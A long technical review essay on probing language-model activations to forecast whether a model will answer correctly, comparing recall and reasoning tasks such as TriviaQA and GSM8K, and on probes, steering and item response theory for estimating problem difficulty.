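Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly. For each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, they sampled 30 answers and calculated the share that were correct. They added an output at the last token of the question and trained the whole model to predict this share there. The forecast uses only the prompt, but because the whole model was trained, unlike with a probe on a frozen model, the training may have created some of the information it depends on.

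The AUROCs below are for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. The model counts as succeeding on a question if more than half of its sampled answers were correct.

| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
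| GSM8K word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Forecasts learned from trivia transferred poorly to GSM8K and slightly worse to LAMBADA, which involves no multi-step calculation. They were better on arithmetic than on trivia itself. So already in 2022, whether a task required recall or reasoning didn't neatly predict how well the forecasts transferred.

In the GSM8K row, adding arithmetic, code and LAMBADA to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, even though the data still contained no GSM8K problems. The model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, so these are forecasts of reasoned answers. The 0.752 is uncertain because few problems had correct answers in more than half of the model's samples, and the AUROC depends heavily on those few.

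Two further experiments tested whether the forecast depends on text in the prompt other than the question. The forecast for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On GSM8K, forecasts generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a worked solution, though wrong solutions raised them less than right ones. The forecast therefore can't measure only how obscure the topic is, since it changed within each experiment while the topic stayed the same.

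### The six-model experiment

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied the same question using frozen open models and a much simpler forecaster, the difference-of-means direction. Besides TriviaQA and GSM8K, they used four datasets of their own. Cities has questions about which country a city is in, Notable People about birth years, and Medals about which country won gold in a given Olympic event. The fourth contains sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". Each prompt included three solved examples, and the models answered with greedy decoding.

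The researchers computed the direction from TriviaQA activations at the layer that had worked best for trivia, and then applied it to all six datasets. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Arithmetic | Notable People | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
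| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.578 |

The direction transfers well to Cities and to arithmetic, sometimes with a higher AUROC than on TriviaQA. It does less well on Medals. On GSM8K, where the word problems take several steps, it is close to guessing for every model, even though it works on arithmetic.

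A shortage of trivia questions can't explain the failure. Training on about 2,560 of them matched the results of training on all 48,540, and the GSM8K scores stayed near 0.5 at every training set size.

The questions with the highest and lowest scores suggest what the direction detects. Among the Notable People questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The lowest scores went to questions that the model answered with "I don't know". The researchers counted these answers as wrong, so part of the AUROC on factual questions comes from forecasting when a model will decline to answer.

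The direction may therefore largely track how familiar the subject of a question is. That would be little help on GSM8K, where nearly every problem is about everyday things like hair clips or babysitting and the difficulty is in the calculation. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

### Where the baselines win

On TriviaQA, the direction predicts the model's success less well than the question's text does. The table compares the direction with the paper's two embedding predictors, logistic regression and decision trees, both trained on the same trivia questions. The last three columns give results for GSM8K, with the model's stated confidence as the third method.

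| Model | TriviaQA: direction | TriviaQA: logistic | TriviaQA: trees | GSM8K: direction | GSM8K: logistic | GSM8K: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.552 | 0.576 | 0.503 |
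| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.525 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.577 |

The decision trees beat the direction on TriviaQA for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. The paper's main results leave out the trees and include only the logistic regression, which beats the direction for five of the six. With tens of thousands of graded examples, an outside text encoder forecasts success on similar trivia better than the direction does. The direction is a crude difference of means, though, and a probe fitted to the same activations might close the gap.

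When the topics change, the direction beats both embedding predictors for every model on Cities, Notable People and arithmetic, so it contains some information that transfers. On arithmetic, the logistic regression does worse than guessing for five of the six models, scoring below 0.5 and as low as 0.337 for the DeepSeek distillation. A text predictor trained on trivia presumably learns which topics are hard, which doesn't help it tell an easy sum from a difficult one.

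The direction does not always score highest. On Medals, the logistic regression beats it for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.622 against 0.586). On arithmetic, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B reaches 0.913, against 0.835 for the direction. On GSM8K, the direction comes first for only two models, but no method trained on trivia gets above about 0.6 for any model.

### Failed transfer is not unpredictability

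Testing whether success on GSM8K can be forecast requires a probe trained on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one for each model and report its accuracy as a yes-or-no classifier in an appendix. On GSM8K, these classifiers have accuracies between 0.654 and 0.671, compared with 0.500 to 0.503 for classifiers that use the TriviaQA direction.

The paper calls these figures "accuracy", but they are almost certainly balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 for a classifier that always gives the same prediction, whatever the solve rate. Ordinary accuracy is unlikely to come out at 0.50 for six models whose solve rates range from 10.7% to 44.3%. The distinction matters because the models fail most of the problems. Mistral 7B solves 10.7% of GSM8K, so an ordinary accuracy of 0.659 would be worse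 than the 0.893 obtained by always predicting failure.

If scores follow a bell curve, as assumed before, balanced accuracy can be converted into an approximate AUROC. The paper gives both measures for TriviaQA, and the converted values there are within 0.005 of the reported AUROC for all six models. For the probes trained on GSM8K, the conversion gives AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.73.

Success on GSM8K's word problems is moderately predictable from the same models' activations, at the same layers where the trivia direction fails. For Ministral 8B, the classifier is as accurate on GSM8K (0.671) as on TriviaQA (0.670) when trained on each. For three of the six models, success is easier to predict on GSM8K than on Medals, a purely factual dataset.

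The paper has no text baseline trained on GSM8K, so the probes may be detecting something as simple as the length of the problem. The result refutes the claim that success at reasoning is unpredictable, but it doesn't show that the activations help predict success beyond what the problem's wording already provides.

The drop in accuracy from about 0.66 to 0.50 also exaggerates how badly the trivia direction transfers. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, which the researchers chose on the training data. On a new dataset, all the scores can land on one side of that cut-off even when they rank the questions well. This happened with Ministral 8B on Cities, where the trivia direction has an AUROC of 0.840 but an accuracy of 0.500. The AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K are better evidence that transfer to that dataset fails, because they don't depend on a cut-off.

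That failure depends partly on the layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction has an AUROC of 0.499 on GSM8K at layer 76, the best of the tested layers for trivia, and 0.625 at layer 32. For the DeepSeek distillation, the AUROC is 0.554 at layer 44 and 0.642 at layer 12. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the layers by looking at the GSM8K results. For Ministral 8B, the best layer for GSM8K is layer 2 of 36, where activations are still close to the wording of the prompt, so the direction may be detecting a surface feature of the problems.

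Transfer can also be poor between factual datasets. The directions computed from the smaller datasets are mostly at right angles to each other, with Cities and Notable People as the main exception, so a direction that works well on one dataset may have little to do with the direction for another. Transfer between two kinds of maths can work, however. The MATH probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues reached about 0.7 on GSM8K.

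### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A probe's AUROC is 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, roughly 0.72 on GSM8K, and about 0.84 on MATH for some of the models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested. Someone could use these numbers to argue that success at maths is harder to forecast than success at trivia, or that it is easier. Neither conclusion follows, because too much else differs between the experiments. Even the forecasts for GSM8K alone come from very different set-ups:

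| | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Lugoloobi and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Kadavath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Examples show only final answers | Yes | Yes |
| Performance on GSM8K | 11–44% solved | 90–94% solved at low and high effort | Few problems solved in most samples |
| Forecaster | Difference of means | Fitted linear probe | Whole model retrained |
| Training data | GSM8K | GSM8K | Trivia, with or without three other tasks |
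| Result on GSM8K | Balanced accuracy 0.65–0.67 | AUROC 0.66–0.77 | AUROC 0.62 or 0.75 |

The difference in prompting may be the most important. For GSM8K, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prompted the models for a boxed integer and gave three examples in which the answer directly follows the problem. In one, the problem is how many pages Julie should read tomorrow to finish half of what remains of her book, and the response is just 42. The prompt doesn't forbid written reasoning, and the paper doesn't report response lengths, but the low solve rates suggest that the models mostly answered directly, as in the examples. If so, the GSM8K results are about how much arithmetic a model can do without writing out its steps.

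Afzal and colleagues found that whether Llama-3.1-8B reasoned in writing changed its grade on 41% to 46% of the problems in each of their sets. With written reasoning, the model solved half of the problems in each set. Without it, the model solved only 9% of the AQuA problems, 18% of the Olympiad problems and 26% of the Chinese school exercises. Most of the problems whose grade changed were solved only with written reasoning, but 3% to 8% of each set were solved only without it. A probe for direct answers and a probe for reasoned answers therefore have quite different labels to predict, even on identical problems.

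The mix of difficulty also limits how high an AUROC can go. Suppose a model gets half of its sampled answers right on each of two datasets. In the first, it has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 5% chance on the rest, while in the second the chances are 60% and 40%. A forecaster that knows these chances exactly gets an AUROC of 0.95 on the first dataset and 0.60 on the second. A lower AUROC for maths could therefore be due entirely to the dataset having fewer very easy and very hard problems, rather than to how the model reasons.

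The probes also differ. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use one unfitted direction at a layer chosen for trivia, while Lugoloobi and colleagues tune the layer, position and penalty separately for each dataset. These differences give the maths probes an advantage that is unrelated to the kind of task.

A fair comparison would use the same models and the same kind of probe for both tasks, train each probe on the same number of examples, and choose the layer separately for each task. The two sets of questions would need matching distributions of success rates, estimated by sampling several answers to each question. Each task would also need its own baseline that predicts success from the prompt's text, trained on the same examples as the probe.

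An experiment comparing forecasts of reasoning and recall should separate recall from direct answering, which existing comparisons mix together. It could include one-step and multi-step factual questions, along with a set of maths problems that the models answer twice, once directly and once with written reasoning. If the AUROC differed between the two sets of maths answers, the written reasoning would explain the difference. If it stayed the same but multi-step questions, both factual and mathematical, were harder to forecast than one-step questions, the number of steps would be the better explanation. None of the experiments described here controls for all of these factors.

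### Is recall settled at the prompt and reasoning computed later?

Factual success might be easier to forecast than reasoning success, plausibly because a model can retrieve a fact while it processes the question. Its activations at the last prompt token may then already reflect whether the retrieval worked. A multi-step calculation happens mostly while the model writes its response, so at the end of the prompt there is no answer yet to be right or wrong.

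This explanation doesn't fit the GSM8K result if the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested mostly answered without written reasoning. Those models would have had only a few tokens after the question in which to compute anything, so postponing the calculation to a long chain of thought couldn't be why the trivia direction failed. The explanation could still be right for models that do reason in writing, for which there is more direct evidence.

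Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest support in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave models small arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" and trained linear probes to read each variable's value at every token and layer. The probes predict the number itself, so they test whether the model has already computed it.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the prompt decoded B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. During the written reasoning, probes decoded both values correctly at least 97% of the time. Across nine models, the best accuracy for A before the reasoning ranged from 17.8% to 26.0%. It was exactly 17.8% for five models, which is probably the accuracy of always guessing the most common digit. By the end of the prompt, the models had apparently done part of the first step and almost none of the second.

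The researchers then checked which activations influence the final answer. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on one problem, saved its activations, and put some of them into a run on a different problem to see whether the answer changed to match the first problem's. Activations from the written reasoning often changed it, while activations from the prompt had little effect. Even the value of B that could be partly read from the prompt activations hardly influenced the value of B that the model wrote later.

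This is good evidence that models compute the answers to such problems while they write, but it doesn't show that their success is hard to forecast. The models solved these problems with nearly 100% accuracy, so anyone could have forecast success from the format of the prompt. A probe can likewise predict success from signs that the model is able to solve the problem, even if the model hasn't computed the answer yet. Kudo and colleagues draw the same distinction when they discuss the probes of Afzal and colleagues, which predict whether a model will succeed rather than what it will answer.

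Kudo and colleagues also describe a 2025 LessWrong post by Kyle Cox that tested the contrast between recall and reasoning more directly. Cox trained probes to predict a model's yes-or-no answer from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. The probes predicted answers well for sports questions, which a model can answer from memory, but poorly for a logical deduction task. This fits the explanation, but these probes also predicted the answer itself rather than whether it would be correct.

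Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Physics of Language Models* that models do some of their planning before they write the first step. They trained small transformers, similar to GPT-2, from scratch on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. Each problem mentions many quantities, but the model needs only some of them for the answer. A nearly linear probe applied at the end of the prompt identified which quantities were needed with over 99% accuracy, even on problems as long as the longest in training.

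This is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' findings, because the probe finds the plan in the prompt activations, while the model still computes the values as it writes. Errors in the plan could make some failures predictable. When a model computed a quantity it didn't need, the probe had usually marked that quantity as needed before the solution began.

As Ye and colleagues say, this is a way of foreseeing mistakes before the first step, but those mistakes are unnecessary steps in solutions that reach the right answer. For solutions with wrong answers, they found the matching errors in activations from just before the faulty step, which was often well into the solution. They also caution against assuming that their results apply directly to large models trained on ordinary text.

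The evidence from large reasoning models concerns a different outcome, whether a model will call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. To forecast this, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained logistic regression probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B with two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes had AUROCs above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dipped, then recovered. Forecasts from the start of the reasoning agreed with forecasts from the end in more than 80% of cases.

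The AUROCs are impressive, but the decision to call a tool depends on whether the listed tools suit the request, and the prompt contains all of that information. Some prompts in one benchmark list no tools, which makes the outcome obvious. The paper has no text baseline, so we can't tell how much of the forecast a good text classifier could match. The model may also be wrong to call a tool, so predicting that decision is of little help in predicting whether the final result will be correct.

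Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models by adding the difference between the average activations for calling and not calling a tool. At the greatest strength, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered toward or away from calling a tool. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it set the volume to 100. A vector from an unrelated task reversed no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-calling vector.

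However, the researchers steered the activations during both the prompt and the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the decision at some point, but it can't show that the state at the end of the prompt had already determined the decision. To test that, they would have to steer only the prompt activations.

The other half of the explanation, that models determine what facts they will recall while processing the prompt, also needs testing. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions also trained to follow instructions. Using 1,000 multiple-choice questions, they trained logistic regression probes on the last layer's activation before the first response token. The AUROC was higher for the instruction-tuned version at all four model sizes, by 0.08 on average. AUROCs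 ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 for instruction-tuned models and from 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama base models.

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have mostly the same factual knowledge, so knowledge alone doesn't determine how well a prompt-only probe works. Part of the difference in probe performance may come from when the models answer. On short factual questions, instruction-tuned models answer immediately, while base models tend to write a few filler tokens first. Forecasts also improved more for base models after one generated token, but only by 0.03, compared with 0.005 for instruction-tuned models. Guessing may also explain some of the difference. If base models guess more often on multiple-choice questions, more of their correct answers are lucky guesses, which a probe can't forecast.

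Recall can also go wrong after the first token. On short trivia questions, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B gave 1,659 wrong answers. In 610 of them, it had assigned a probability of at least 20% to first tokens that fit the correct answer and picked one of these tokens, but then completed the answer incorrectly. An example of such an error is answering "Adam Levine" when the right answer is "Adam Smith". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the shared first token doesn't prove the model had started to give the right answer, since "Adam" may have been the start of "Adam Levine" all along. Still, a model produces even a two-word fact in more than one step, so recall differs from written reasoning partly because reasoning has many more steps that can go wrong.

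## Problem difficulty for people and for the model

A probe that predicts success on maths problems may mostly be detecting which problems are hard. A problem can be hard for people, for a particular model or for language models in general, and researchers have trained probes on labels for each kind of difficulty.

### Human difficulty, model difficulty and uncertainty

Human difficulty is how hard a problem is for people, estimated from test-takers' results. Model difficulty is how hard it is for a particular model, measured by that model's success rate.

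A problem's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for a model. One problem from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers $a < b$ from 1 to 57 for which $a^2$ leaves a smaller remainder than $b^2$ when divided by 57. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, rate it as harder for people than 70% of the problems in their maths collection. Contestants have to spot a symmetry, because checking all 1,596 pairs by hand would take too long, but a model that can write and run a short program can check every pair. Conversely, a child can count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but several leading models of 2024 often answered two instead of three, partly because they process words as tokens of several letters.

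*RIDE* (2025) reports a similar mismatch on a larger scale. It compares 35 models' accuracy on 2,000 maths questions with the questions' human difficulty levels from Art of Problem Solving, an online maths community, and finds that the models' error rates deviate from those levels.

Uncertainty is different from both kinds of difficulty. The usual measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

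$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy is 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but only 0.08 bits if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. A model can have almost no entropy at any step and still get a problem wrong every time, which makes the problem as difficult as possible for that model. It can also have high entropy because it could start its response with either "First" or "Let", even though the choice doesn't affect its chance of success.

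### Item response theory

The share of people who solve a problem is a poor measure of its difficulty when different people take different tests. For example, half of the participants might solve a problem from the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school students, and half might solve a much harder problem from the AIME, which admits only high scorers from earlier contests.

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimates people's abilities and problems' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the chance that person $u$ solves problem $i$ is

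$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_u - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_u$ is the person's ability and $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. For two invented students and two invented problems, the formula gives:

| | Easy problem ($b = 0$) | Hard problem ($b = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average student ($\theta = 0$) | 50% | 12% |
| Strong student ($\theta = 2$) | 88% | 50% |

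If only average students tried the easy problem and only strong students tried the hard one, half of each group would succeed. The model can distinguish the two problems' difficulty only with a link between the groups, such as problems that both groups tried or outside information about their abilities. Ding and colleagues use Art of Problem Solving's 1-to-10 ratings of whole competitions as their reference standard.

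Multiple-choice tests also need an allowance for guessing. With a probability $c_i$ of guessing correctly, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-(\theta_u - b_i)}}$$

With five options, $c_i$ might be 0.2, which raises the average student's chance on the hard problem from 12% to 30%. Ding and colleagues fit this version with Bayesian methods, which also give a margin of error for each difficulty. They rescale the difficulties to run from 0 to 1.

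### How Easy2Hard-Bench labels its problems

Easy2Hard-Bench has six parts. For three of them, the difficulty labels come from people's results, and for the other three they come from the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard:

| Part | Problems | Whose results | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | Maths contests, from AMC 8 to HMMT | People | Item response theory |
| E2H-Codeforces | Programming contests | People | Glicko-2 |
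| E2H-Lichess | Chess puzzles | People | Glicko-2 |
| E2H-GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Models | Item response theory |
| E2H-ARC | Science questions | Models | Item response theory |
| E2H-Winogrande | Commonsense questions | Models | Item response theory |

Glicko-2 is a rating system from chess. Ding and colleagues treat every attempt at a problem as a game between the person and the problem. The problem's rating goes up when someone fails to solve it, and by more if that person has a high rating. Unlike item response theory, Glicko-2 allows for people improving over time.

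To check the difficulty labels that came from models, the researchers asked 50 people to say which of two problems was harder. The majority answer matched the labels on 94% of GSM8K pairs, but only 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of Winogrande pairs. This comparison measures which problems look harder to people, not which ones they would get wrong.

### Probing 60 models for difficulty

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 500 problems each from AMC, Codeforces and GSM8K, and saved activations from every layer at each token that the chat template adds after the prompt. They split each set of problems into five parts, trained a probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and averaged the Spearman correlations over the five choices of test part.

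| Problems | Best correlation | Model with the best probe | Range over all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.88 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.82–0.88 |
| Codeforces | 0.81 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.52–0.81 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.37–0.58 |

The best probes mostly used middle layers and the last token. For Codeforces, the best probe was at the last token for half of the models and within the last five tokens for the others. For the maths problems, it could be anywhere in the last sixteen tokens. The reported score is the highest across all layers and positions, so it is somewhat inflated.

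Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent a problem's difficulty for people well but its difficulty for other models poorly. The comparison between AMC and GSM8K can't establish this, because the problems differ as well as the labels. AMC ranges from middle-school questions to near-Olympiad ones, while GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems. A probe could rank AMC problems fairly well just by detecting which contest each came from, but GSM8K has no such groups. The people in Ding and colleagues' survey also mostly agreed with the GSM8K labels, so these labels seem to reflect difficulty for people too.

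Larger models tend to have better probes. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each model's best correlation $\rho$ and a perfect score:

$$1-\rho = C N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. A model with ten times as many parameters would have a gap about 14% smaller on Codeforces, 10% smaller on AMC and 5% smaller on GSM8K. Model size accounts for only 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC and 12% on GSM8K. Even a model with half a billion parameters reaches 0.82 on AMC, so most of the signal doesn't depend on the model being good at contest maths.

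Asking a model to rate difficulty seems to work less well than probing it. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested several models on questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement score of 0.578 out of 1, while the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the questions' difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) distinguishes predicting which questions others find difficult from having difficulty answering them. A strong model may rate a question as easy for others because the model itself can answer it easily. However, reading questions and contest maths are too different for these results to show how much better a probe would do.

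### Steering and reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether the difficulty direction affects behaviour by adding multiples of the AMC probe's weights to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it solved 500 MATH problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at the strongest setting. Steering towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that accuracy on hard problems rose at the weakest setting. Steering towards "easy" also produced shorter responses with more Python code.

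This result may have a simpler explanation than the model using its estimate of difficulty. Much of the gain may come from stopping a small model from breaking down or from moving it towards code. In the paper's example, the unsteered model repeats the fragment "legitim" until it runs out of tokens, while the steered model writes some code and gives the correct answer. The paper has no comparison with random vectors of the same length, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect may be specific to this model. Vectors computed from MATH's difficulty levels can also change how long a model reasons, which is a separate effect.

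Lugoloobi and Russell then trained the same model on MATH problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the better ones. Accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to 76.2%. They saved the model after every training step and trained new probes on each version. The AMC probes stayed about as good or improved, while the GSM8K probes got worse in most early and middle layers, by up to 50%. After they removed the overall trend across training, versions with better AMC probes had higher accuracy, and versions with better GSM8K probes had slightly lower accuracy.

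They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the representation of human difficulty and that model-derived difficulty labels become misaligned as the model improves. But the analysis covers one training run, and neighbouring versions of the model are nearly identical, so the results have less statistical support than the same number of independent models would give. The GSM8K labels came from other models' attempts and stayed fixed throughout training, so a worse GSM8K probe is no evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's activations became less predictive of which problems it fails.

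### Attention heads and token entropy

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the difficulty signal. They used DeepMath, a set of maths problems with difficulty levels from about 3 to 9. The levels, which they describe as human annotations, are ratings of the problems rather than test-takers' results. A linear probe on the last layer's activation at the last prompt token predicts the level.

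The table shows the Spearman correlations of the probe and of the first response token's entropy with the ratings. The partial correlations measure the agreement that remains after controlling for other variables.

| Model | Probe | Entropy | Probe, given entropy, length and topic | Entropy, given the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.599 | 0.100 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.387 | 0.427 | 0.056 |
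| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.291 | -0.083 |

For the DeepSeek and Llama models, the probe clearly adds information that entropy lacks, and entropy adds almost nothing to the probe. This supports Lee and colleagues' claim that the probe measures more than uncertainty. But for Qwen, the probe's correlation falls from 0.846 to 0.100 once entropy, prompt length and topic are held fixed. Most of what this probe detects could be entropy together with topic or length.

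The probes also lose much of their accuracy on MATH problems, which have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The correlations are 0.467 for Qwen, 0.246 for DeepSeek and 0.410 for Llama. The average prediction still rises with every level for all three models, so the direction transfers to some extent.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers switched off all but one head in a layer and measured how far the remaining head's output pointed along the probe's direction. They compared level 9 problems with level 3 problems. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 responded more to easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 responded more to hard ones. The DeepSeek distillation had the opposite pattern in heads 10 to 13, and Llama had no clear pattern. The differences were strongest in the last layer, partly because the probe was trained on that layer.

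The ablation multiplied one group of heads' output by 0.1 and the other group's by 2. Suppressing Qwen's "easy" heads and boosting its "hard" heads raised the probe's average prediction for level-3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8, while doing the reverse lowered it to 1.6. This result is close to circular, because the researchers chose heads that write along the probe's direction, and changing those heads was bound to change the probe's prediction.

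Lee and colleagues therefore ran a better test, in which they selected the heads on one set of problems and measured the effect with a new probe on another. They also changed random heads and heads with activations of similar size. The numbers are changes in predicted difficulty:

| Heads changed | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards easy: selected heads | -0.135 | -0.653 | -0.273 |
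| Towards easy: random heads | -0.370 | -0.073 | +0.010 |
| Towards easy: heads of similar size | -0.158 | +0.537 | -0.056 |
| Towards hard: selected heads | -0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Towards hard: random heads | -0.139 | +0.039 | -0.082 |
| Towards hard: heads of similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | -0.030 |

In the "easy" direction, the selected heads pass the test for DeepSeek and Llama but fail it for Qwen, where random heads have a larger effect. In the "hard" direction, only DeepSeek's selected heads have a sizeable effect of the right sign, and other heads of similar size have twice that effect. The evidence that specific heads carry difficulty is therefore weakest for Qwen, even though Qwen has the clearest map of heads.

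Changing the heads affected responses, but not consistently. In Qwen, changes in either direction shortened the response. In Llama, the change towards "hard" lengthened it.

Lee and colleagues also applied the probe to each token while Qwen solved a level-9 problem. When the model wrote numbers, predicted difficulty was often high and entropy close to zero. They argue that this makes the probe more informative, since one wrong number can ruin a solution. But they trained the probe only at the end of the prompt, so a high score on a digit mid-solution may just mean that activations over digits look different.

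### Estimating the model's own difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell, and Lee and colleagues, use probes to predict ratings that don't depend on the model being probed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*The LLM Already Knows*, 2025) instead predict whether a problem is hard for that model. They call a problem easy if the model solves it in all three attempts, and hard otherwise. This rule is strict, since a problem the model solves 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of being labeled hard.

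Their predictor is a small neural network that estimates the expected quality of the final answer from the last layer's activation. They train it on whole responses. At the last token, its output should match the response's grade, and at every earlier token it should match its own output one token later:

$$V(s_t) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $V$ is the expected quality, $s_t$ is the model's state after $t$ tokens and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Information about the grade thus spreads back to the state at the end of the prompt, which is the only state the predictor needs when it is used.

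For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, the AUROC is 0.94 on the general questions in MMBench, 0.93 on the science questions in ScienceQA, 0.86 on the maths problems with images in MathVista, and 0.67 on GSM8K. Asking the model how hard each question is gives about 0.5 on nearly all of the datasets. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a simple text classifier on the same labels, so the highest scores may come from recognising types of question. The 0.67 on GSM8K is no better than what ordinary probes get on that dataset.

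The predictor transfers fairly well from ScienceQA to MMBench (0.89) but not from one model to another. It scores 0.47 to 0.50 when trained on Qwen2.5-7B and tested on Llama-3.1-8B. This low score doesn't show that different problems are hard for the two models, because each model arranges its activations in its own way, and a predictor trained on one would probably fail on the other even if the same problems were hard for both.

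### Both kinds of difficulty on the same problems

A direct comparison of human and model difficulty needs both labels for the same problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues made one with E2H-AMC in 2026. They trained one set of probes on the human ratings and another on each model's success rate. These are the Spearman correlations on the test problems:

| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: TF-IDF | Human difficulty: length | Success rate: probe | Success rate: TF-IDF | Success rate: length |
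|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

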